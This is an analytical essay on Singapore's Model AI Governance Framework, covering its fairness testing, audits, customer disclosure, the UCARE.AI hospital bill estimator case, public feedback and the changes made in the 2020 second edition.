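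With some invented numbers, let the redness of a car equal the driver's aggression, plus 2 if the driver belongs to that race. The insurer ignores race and charges S$500 plus S$100 per point of redness. A driver of that race with a redness score of 3 pays S$800. The test then has three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved factor. A score of 3, less the 2 points due to race, means an aggression of 1.
2. Change the driver's race and keep the aggression at 1.
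3. Recalculate. The redness score falls to 1 and the premium to S$600.

The driver pays S$200 more because of race, though the insurer never recorded it. If the insurer did record race, it could subtract the 2 points and charge S$600 in both cases. Kusner and colleagues show that an ordinary linear regression on both race and car colour makes this correction by itself, while a regression on colour alone does not. So leaving race out can introduce unfairness.

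A company could easily run the fairness test incorrectly by changing only the race field and rerunning the model. A model that doesn't use that field would give the same answer and appear fair. The Working Group therefore wanted the PDPC to warn that the test matters even when a model takes no demographic information, because language is often a proxy for race in Singapore, as neighbourhood is in the United States. It also asked the PDPC to move the test out of the list of practices for repeatability, where companies with explainable models might overlook it.

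The proper test requires the insurer to have a causal model of how race affects everything else in the data, which Kusner and colleagues call a strong assumption. If race added only 1 point of redness, the same driver would have an aggression of 2 and a counterfactual premium of S$700, so the overcharge would halve. Two honest analysts could disagree about how much redness race adds, and the insurer's data might not show which of them is right.

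The test can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose prejudiced employers reject members of one racial group, who then default on loans more often because they are out of work. A bank that predicted every default correctly would still fail the test, because the applicants' race contributed to the defaults. Kusner and colleagues consider this a merit, because the bank would otherwise pass on the effects of the employers' prejudice. A bank might reply that it would have to make worse loans to correct a wrong it did not commit. The PDPC recommended the test in two sentences and did not discuss this conflict.

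### Who can ask for an algorithm audit

An algorithm audit examines how an algorithm actually operates. In Annex A of the first edition, the PDPC reserved audits for cases where such an examination is necessary and a regulator has asked for it, so an applicant who suspects discrimination cannot start one. The regulator can request the audit from the company, or the AI provider can conduct one to help its customer answer the regulator.

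The PDPC also advised companies to consider whether the information they already provide is enough, who will read the report, what they can show about how they handle data, and how to protect commercially valuable algorithms. It warned that audits are expensive, may require outside experts, and produce reports that most people would not understand. These are real drawbacks, but a summary could make the findings clear to a layperson, and the PDPC acknowledged that an audit is most useful when the company's own information is in doubt.

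The PDPC had been more favourable to audits in 2018, when it listed them among the practices that promote traceability and wrote that they can foster consumer trust if done well. The Working Group proposed specific triggers for an audit, such as a system beginning to grossly favour one demographic group. It also suggested letting the public query part of a system and test the answers for fairness, which would reveal some problems without exposing the code.

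### What customers learn and what they can do

The fourth area, customer relationship management, begins with disclosure. Companies should give general information on whether their products or services use AI and, where appropriate, how much it contributes to decisions about individuals. They should write in plain language, which they can check with standard readability tests. They may also publish summaries of their ethical evaluations.

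A company should also have a policy on what to explain. The policy may cover how the AI works in the decision-making process, the reasons for a specific decision, and its consequences. The company can explain these to everybody in advance or to individuals who ask. The PDPC left the content of the policy open, so a company's policy could be to give only general explanations.

Companies should test user interfaces before deployment. They can tell users that a chatbot is answering them, and should tell them if their replies will be used to train it. The PDPC warned that some users may deliberately type bad language or nonsense, which would affect the training.

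On opting out, the PDPC listed six factors to consider:

- the degree of risk or harm to the individual
- whether the harm is reversible
- whether another way of making the decision is available
- the cost or trade-offs of that alternative
- the complexity and inefficiency of running two systems
- technical feasibility

Only the first two concern the customer directly. The others mostly concern the company's convenience, and the PDPC did not rank them, so a company can nearly always find a reason not to offer an opt-out. In 2018 the PDPC acknowledged the same costs but concluded that organisations should consider providing an opt-out, particularly where a decision could significantly affect someone. In 2019 it asked only that they think carefully about whether to offer one. A company that decides against an opt-out should consider other forms of recourse, such as a review of the decision.

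The PDPC wrote that companies "should" have one channel for feedback and another for reviewing decisions. But it then described the review channel as something companies "can consider", so it is unclear how strongly the PDPC recommended that channel. Through the feedback channel, people can correct inaccurate personal data and ask about what the company has inferred about them. The Working Group wanted the framework to include a way for consumers to challenge AI decisions and other outputs that affect them, such as translations and predictions.

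### The hospital bill estimator

Annex C describes the first edition's only real-world case, a system built by the Singapore company UCARE.AI that estimates a patient's bill before admission. It serves four private hospitals owned by Parkway Pantai: Mount Elizabeth, Mount Elizabeth Novena, Gleneagles and Parkway East. The hospitals had previously based estimates on simple statistics for each surgical procedure or diagnosis, which were costly to update and often wrong. UCARE.AI's system went live in November 2018 and also considers the patient's age, existing illnesses and frequency of visits, as Koh reported in *Parkway Pantai hospitals launch AI-powered predictive hospital bill estimation system in Singapore*.

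#### How much more accurate it was

According to Annex C, the system improved accuracy fourfold. The annex gives no figures, but *Keeping a close AI on the future* (Navarro, 2020), a feature on IMDA's website, reported a rise from 23% to 82%, or about 3.6 times. Koh wrote that the 82% was an average, and that eventually all patients would receive estimates within 18% of the final bill. On a bill of S$20,000, such an estimate could be off by up to S$3,600. An average of 82% does not guarantee this for every patient, since some estimates can be much further off than others.

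Yan, a data scientist who presented the system at a conference in 2019, gave a more modest figure, a 55% fall in the mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between the estimate and the bill). The two results may be compatible, because an average in dollars gives more weight to large bills than an average of percentages does. But "halved the average error" would have sounded more modest to readers of Annex C than "fourfold".

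The starting figure of 23% is also puzzling because it appears again in later projects. IHH Healthcare, the hospitals' parent group, announced its own estimator, FeeAdvisor.ai, in *Flexing Our AI Muscles* (2021). CHI's *Building patient trust through accurate bill estimates*, a project summary on a Singapore platform for healthcare staff, reports that this tool raised accuracy from 23% to 87% by January 2024, while the error rate fell only from 77% to 53%. Accuracy and error rate add up to 100% before the change and 140% after it, so at least one of them cannot mean what it appears to mean. CHI's *Enhance Hospital Fees Estimation for Greater Trust and Assurance* (2025) reports a rise from 23% to 89% for an in-house estimator at Mount Elizabeth Novena. If UCARE.AI's system had reached 82% in that hospital, it is odd that a later one started at 23%. The projects may have measured accuracy differently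 or reused an old baseline, but the summaries do not explain the repeated figure.

#### Governance and human involvement

Annex C says almost nothing about the framework's first area. It mentions weekly meetings with partners and experts, but the Working Group pointed out that it names no one as responsible for the AI and describes no staff training. The PDPC largely answered the first point in a new account of the case in its 2020 *Compendium of Use Cases*. In this account, two lead data scientists build competing models for the same problem, and a team that includes the chief executive validates the results. Medical advisers then check the output for accuracy before the hospital tests the model blind. The account does not mention training in AI ethics.

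For the second area, Annex C does not define harm or assess its probability or severity. It acknowledges possible concerns about a "human-out-of-the-loop" system and responds that the algorithm "is designed to be human-centric". The Working Group rejected this reasoning because a system can serve people's interests or harm them at any level of human involvement.

The human-out-of-the-loop label also conflicts with the rest of the case. Annex C describes a manual override that lets people safely terminate the algorithms, but a human-out-of-the-loop system by definition has no override. The definition does not distinguish between stopping the whole system and intervening in a single estimate. Human-over-the-loop does not fit well either, because in 2019 it meant adjusting parameters while the algorithm runs. The PDPC could have used the case to show where an emergency stop belongs. Its 2020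 account drops the label without assigning another level, but adds that financial counsellors go through the estimate with patients.

#### Data and fairness

Annex C is strongest on the third area. UCARE.AI compares its predictions with actual results, retrains its models automatically and keeps detailed logs. These practices amount to verification, and Annex C says the framework requires the results of inscrutable neural networks to be verified. That requirement is closer to the 2018 discussion paper than to the first edition, which may explain why the Working Group could not find the heading "Trustworthy and Verifiable" in the main text.

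Annex C states that automation makes human bias less likely and that discrimination based on income or insurance coverage "would be effectively negated", but it does not describe how UCARE.AI checked its data for bias. The Working Group replied that the first claim could be made about almost any automated system, and that nothing in the case supports the second. Even if the data exclude income and insurance, other variables may stand in for them. Frequency of visits is a plausible example, since people with generous insurance may go to a private hospital more often.

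In its later account, the PDPC repeated its claim that consistent machine predictions spare patients from human bias, but reported no fairness test. It also wrote that UCARE.AI builds its models from each client's data instead of third-party datasets, although Annex C had presented third-party data as a way to collect less personal data. UCARE.AI may have changed its practice, but the PDPC did not say so.

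Counterfactual fairness would be an awkward test here because an older patient may need a longer stay, and an estimate that ignored this would be less useful to that patient. Comparing errors between groups, which the Working Group recommended for AI systems generally, would make more sense. If estimates were right on average for insured patients but 15% too high for uninsured ones, the hospital would have a problem that it couldn't see from the overall accuracy figure.

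UCARE.AI deliberately leaned towards high estimates. Yan wrote that "a key intent was to bias towards overestimation" to manage patients' expectations. This is defensible, as an unexpectedly large bill is worse for most people than an unexpectedly small one, but a high estimate might also lead someone to postpone an operation they could afford. Annex C describes "more accurate cost forecasting" as a benefit to patients and does not mention the choice to overestimate. Yan and the PDPC both reported almost no complaints, but this is weaker evidence for the system because few patients complain when a bill is lower than expected.

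#### Patients

On the fourth area, Annex C mentions informed consent to the use of data, but does not cover whether patients know that AI produces the estimate, what explanation they receive or how they can question it. The Working Group criticised the lack of an explanation policy and communication channels. Yan adds to the concern by reporting that hospital staff kept their familiar screen and that the change was "invisible to front-line users".

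The PDPC reported in 2020 that UCARE.AI had decided to declare the use of AI to patients as well as to the hospitals' data managers. Admission staff can send the company feedback on estimates. This partly answers the criticism, although patients have to go through staff to give feedback.

The hospitals also guarantee the estimated price of six common procedures, including tonsil and gallbladder removal, which is a stronger protection than the framework recommends. Mount Elizabeth's *Price Guarantee Procedures* states that AI calculates the price from factors such as the surgical code, length of stay, bed type, age and gender. The hospital honours this price even if complications arise during a stay of up to seven days. The guarantee excludes doctors' fees and robotic surgery, and only Singapore residents are eligible.

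For these patients, the hospital bears the cost if the estimate is too low, but it is less clear who does if it is too high. The PDPC wrote that the hospital charges the price first quoted, so a patient whose treatment turned out cheaper than predicted would still pay the full estimate. Mount Elizabeth promises that the bill "will not exceed" the quoted price, which would allow a lower bill.

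## How the framework was received and revised

### Lawyers, companies and scholars

The PDPC began consulting before it published its discussion paper in June 2018. In the paper, it listed 13 public bodies and nine other organisations that had given feedback, and wrote that the two principles had emerged from this consultation. Most of the nine were technology firms or their associations. Legal commentary on the paper was mainly descriptive. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *PDPC Issues Discussion Paper On Artificial Intelligence And Personal Data*, summarised it as a preliminary analysis that proposed an accountability-based framework for businesses.

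Much of the other comment on the first edition was mild. Bryan Tan, a technology lawyer, told Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the framework was "not exhaustive nor evergreen" but a good starting point. Conventus Law (2019) said it was important for organisations that wanted to know the boundaries of what they may do with AI and personal data. WongPartnership's *Introduction of a Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) made clear that the framework is voluntary, so it cannot really mark those boundaries.

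According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore releases Asia’s first Model AI Governance Framework for public consultation*, the PDPC particularly asked for practical examples to illustrate the text and experiences of implementing it. Companies that already used AI could supply both, while the customers about whom AI makes decisions could offer little of either.

IMDA also published endorsements by company executives. Facebook's chief privacy officer, Erin Egan, called the framework "a useful guide for organizations committed to AI governance", and a Grab executive contributed a statement. Both companies had given the PDPC feedback on the first edition before its release, so their approval is not surprising.

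Remolina and Seah welcomed the framework in the text of a speech given in Tokyo in July 2019 by Goh Yihan, the director of their centre at Singapore Management University. They praised the government for not setting prescriptive rules and argued that the market would reward openness, because clients will not use a product if the business cannot explain how its AI delivers results. This answers the worry that companies will ignore voluntary guidance, but only if customers know that AI is involved and can go elsewhere, and few patients, for example, choose a hospital based on the software it uses to estimate bills.

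Remolina and Seah, specialists sympathetic to the framework, also read a firmer rule into it than the PDPC had written. In their account, severe harm calls for more human involvement, and "life-and-death situations should always require a human to make the ultimate call". The PDPC had asked only that a person be able to take control of a safety-critical system or, failing that, shut it down safely. Their reading suggests that companies could also fill this gap with rules of their own.

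In the speech, Remolina and Seah warned that people can misuse technology however good the governance framework is, and that few citizens have the skills to help shape a data-driven economy. They described a Singapore trial that put sensors on doors to monitor elderly residents, some of whom disliked being treated as vulnerable and covered the sensors with towels. The centre took a generally favourable view, but it was not a complete outsider, since IMDA had helped to fund it.

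According to the same speech, Singapore won a top award in April 2019 at the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, a United Nations event. The framework, the Advisory Council and the research programme that Goh led all contributed to the award, so it is weak evidence about the framework's quality.

LawTech.Asia, a law and technology organisation, sent the PDPC a response on 24 June 2019. Lim's (2019) summary, *LawTech.Asia’s Response to Public Consultation on Model AI Governance Framework*, explained that the response included a version of the framework for legal technology firms. LawTech.Asia also asked the PDPC to elaborate on some of its guidelines and specify more clearly what they were meant to achieve. Legal Hackers Seoul, which republished the summary, praised the framework's emphasis on procedural due process. The two views are compatible, since a company can follow a careful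 procedure without knowing what result it should aim for.

### The Non-Profit Working Group on AI

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI sent a much longer response two days later. Its members came from DataKind SG, Effective Altruism SG, universities and the data science profession. They met regularly for three months and annotated the first edition paragraph by paragraph, often comparing it with the principles for AI in finance issued by Singapore's central bank and the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. One contributor worked at the same university centre as Remolina and Seah. The group published the response hoping to start a conversation between civil society, researchers, industry and government.

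The group agreed that companies needed baseline guidance, but objected to how the PDPC had consulted. The minister, S Iswaran, had written in the foreword that academics, industry leaders and technologists took part. However, the group pointed out that the 19 organisations named in the acknowledgements were all corporations or trade organisations. It noted that, under the PDPC's own annex of ethical principles, organisations should give weight to the judgments of communities affected by data practices. The group wanted the PDPC to seek out academics and civil society, and suggested citizen juries, in which members of the public study an issue and give their views.

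The Working Group's objection to the framework's treatment of bought-in AI concerned responsibility as well as the exclusion of updated off-the-shelf software. Company A might buy a base model from company B, train it on data that company C maintains, and then deploy it. If the system discriminates, any of the three could be at fault. The group proposed that A, as the deployer, should remain responsible for meeting the framework's standards and obtain guarantees from its suppliers where necessary. A and B might share the duty to explain the model, since both had trained it. The group compared this with how the law divides liability among the manufacturers of a product's parts.

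The group also thought competition would discourage companies from adopting costly voluntary measures. It suggested that the PDPC convene meetings where companies could show each other that they were able and willing to follow the framework. Such meetings might help a company that would act responsibly if its rivals did, but only if it could verify what the rivals said, since promises are easy to make.

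The group also criticized the framework for dealing mainly with harms of allocation, such as an unfair refusal of a loan. It wanted the PDPC to cover harms of representation as well, in which AI stereotypes people or leaves them out. One example was a voice system that understands only American or British accents, from which some users learn that the product was not made for them.

The group did not think procedures alone could prevent such failures. A company might assume that everyone in Singapore speaks English, Malay, Mandarin or Tamil, and then discriminate against people who speak none of them, even if its data contain no statistical bias. The group therefore wanted the PDPC to stress critical reflection by staff as well as compliance with the framework. The group is probably right, but critical reflection is hard to write into guidance because an outsider can't easily tell whether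 it happened, even if a company documents a meeting held for that purpose.

### What the second edition changed

The second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* appeared on 21 January 2020. In the foreword, Iswaran credited the experiences of organisations that had adopted AI and feedback from Singapore's participation in European Commission and OECD expert groups. The PDPC's summary of changes does not link any change to a particular respondent, so even where the new text matches a request from the Working Group, the PDPC may have had another reason for the change.

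The clearest match is the new title of the section on human involvement. The group had proposed "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight", and the PDPC's title likewise makes clear that the section is about the role of people. But the PDPC kept the word "decision-making", which the group had wanted to drop.

On bought-in AI, the PDPC left the exclusion of updated off-the-shelf software unchanged, but it added advice for companies that obtain AI from a provider. They may need information about:

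- the data used for training
- how the provider trained and selected the model
- the part people played in developing the algorithm or making decisions
- the algorithm's predictions and how the product uses them
- where in the product the algorithm operates
- safeguards against bias

The PDPC also advised buyers of off-the-shelf AI systems to ask the provider whether the model's results are reproducible. These additions come close to the guarantees the group had proposed, but the PDPC did not say how companies should divide responsibility when something goes wrong.

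The PDPC's guidance partly matched two other requests. The group wanted consumers to be able to challenge AI decisions and other outputs, and the PDPC suggested a channel for contesting "certain categories" of decisions. The group also wanted companies to hold AI outputs to at least the same ethical standard as human ones. The PDPC introduced a "principle of equivalence", but applied it only to disclosure. Under this principle, a bank that gives no reasons when a loan officer refuses an application need not give any when an AI refuses one.

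The group had asked the PDPC to cover all kinds of AI equally, including expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. In 2020 the PDPC instead narrowed the framework's scope, describing it as "mainly applicable to machine learning models". In 2019 it had made a similar reservation only about its advice on data. The narrower scope seems a mistake for much of the text. A bank that refuses loans under hand-written rules can harm applicants as badly as one that uses a neural network, and the advice on human involvement and communication would suit both.

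Generated content also remained a minor part of the framework. Iswaran's foreword mentioned GPT-2, a system that writes text, as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. But the PDPC's revised definition of AI gave predictions, recommendations and classifications as examples of output, and omitted content generation, which the group had proposed adding.

The second edition did not take up the group's proposals on harms of representation, confidential reporting by employees or meetings between competitors.

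#### New technical measures

The PDPC added three measures for algorithms and models. Robustness is a system's ability to cope with errors and faulty input. Reproducibility means that an independent team can get the same results using the organisation's documentation, whereas repeatability means that the organisation itself can get consistent results. Auditability is a system's readiness to have its algorithms, data and design assessed.

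Since these measures can be expensive, the PDPC recommended that a company first identify the features with the greatest impact on stakeholders, then the measures that would be most effective in building trust. The second step could mislead a company, because a measure can build trust without making the model safer. For example, a well-written explanation might reassure customers about a biased model more cheaply than a test that exposed the bias.

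The PDPC considered explainability (or repeatability), robustness and regular tuning essential enough to include in deployment, to varying extents. Traceability had been one of the three main concepts for algorithms in 2019, but the PDPC now grouped it with reproducibility and auditability as more resource-intensive measures for specific features or situations.

Some of the new company examples are more precise than the guidance around them. The recruitment technology firm pymetrics, for example, uses the American "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. If an employer screens 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women and selects 50 of the men, it must select at least 40 of the women.

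This gives companies a test of fairness between groups, which the Working Group had found missing from the principles. It differs from counterfactual fairness, which concerns individuals. A model could select 40 women and still reject another woman it would have accepted if she were a man.

#### From "should" to "may wish to consider"

The PDPC also softened many of its recommendations, a change that its summary does not mention.

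| Subject | First edition (2019) | Second edition (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the framework | "should be used by" organisations that rely on AI predictions for certain decisions | Organisations "should consider using" it |
| Features of internal governance | "should include some or all" | "may wish to consider including" |
| Disclosure that AI is in use | "should provide general information" | "are encouraged to provide general information" |
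| Policy on explanations | "should develop a policy" | "are encouraged to develop a policy" |
| Option to opt out | "should consider carefully" | "may wish to consider carefully" |

The first edition stated that companies should disclose their use of AI, while the second only encouraged them to. The change had no legal effect because both editions are voluntary. However, if a company claimed to follow the framework but didn't disclose its use of AI, a customer could object more easily under the first edition. Under the second, the company could reply that the PDPC had merely encouraged disclosure.

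The PDPC did not soften all of the wording. The two guiding principles still use "should". The PDPC now wrote that it "would be helpful" for departments to work together on data, but kept "must" in a highlighted quotation on the same page.

#### Who gave feedback

The list of acknowledgements grew from 19 names to 38. Eighteen of the original organisations remained, and the 20 new ones included Apple, Google, LawTech.Asia and the Non-Profit Working Group itself. This partly addresses the complaint about missing voices, but most of those listed are still companies, and none is a university or consumer association. The list also includes all eight companies whose practices are used as examples in the second edition.

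### How many companies adopted it

The government's figure for adoption comes from an IMDA press release of 22 January 2020, *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation*. According to its subheading, fifteen global companies had "taken up" the framework. But a footnote refers to "takeup and alignment from over fifteen organisations", and one of the eight it names is a school, Ngee Ann Polytechnic.

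IMDA did not define take-up or alignment. A bank that started to review its models because of the framework would presumably count, but so might one whose practices already matched it. The figure therefore cannot show how much the framework changed companies' practices. An independent survey would be better evidence, especially if it included companies that had read the framework and decided against using it.

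IMDA released two companion documents with the second edition. One of them, the *Compendium of Use Cases*, replaced the first edition's single case, the hospital bill estimator. It describes how organisations of different sizes and sectors "implemented or aligned" their practices with all four areas. But it is a collection of successes, and a company deciding whether to adopt the framework would also want to know where others had struggled.

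The other document, the *Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations*, helps a company compare its own practices with the framework. More than 60 organisations contributed to it, about four times the number that the government counted as having adopted the framework. IMDA described the guide as the result of its collaboration with the World Economic Forum's centre. Companies use the guide to assess themselves, whereas the "measurement matrix" that the partners had announced a year earlier would have let outsiders assess them.

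### Later guidance in Singapore and ASEAN

In 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics that uses the framework's four areas, under nearly the same titles as the second edition. It also includes the framework's three levels of human involvement and its matrix of probability and severity.

Singapore's government has added instruments to meet needs that the framework did not. One is AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit. SIIA, the software trade body whose ethical principles the PDPC had drawn on in 2019, explained that the toolkit uses standardised tests to check the performance of AI systems against internationally recognised principles (SIIA, 2024). This gives companies something more concrete than a description of their procedures.

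Generative AI now has its own framework, and the software industry group BSA (2024) commented on the draft in March 2024. In January 2026, IMDA released another framework for AI agents, which can carry out tasks in several steps. IMDA kept the idea of matching human involvement to risk, but it now asks companies to decide at which points a person must approve an agent's action. The same agent might draft emails and make payments, so a single level of human involvement for the whole system would be too crude.

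In 2023 the PDPC consulted on guidelines for using personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. CAIDG (2023), the Singapore Management University centre that had welcomed the first edition, responded that the framework still did not define "AI system", although the second edition does define "AI".

By July 2026 the PDPC was consulting on similar guidelines for generative AI. BSA (2026) urged it to retain a distinction between model providers, system providers and system deployers. The first edition had only two roles, the AI solution provider and the organisation that deploys its product. The three-way division better fits the chain of suppliers that the Working Group described in 2019. The guidelines also concern duties under the Personal Data Protection Act, such as giving people access to their data and correcting errors. Companies must meet these duties, whereas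 following the framework's advice is voluntary.
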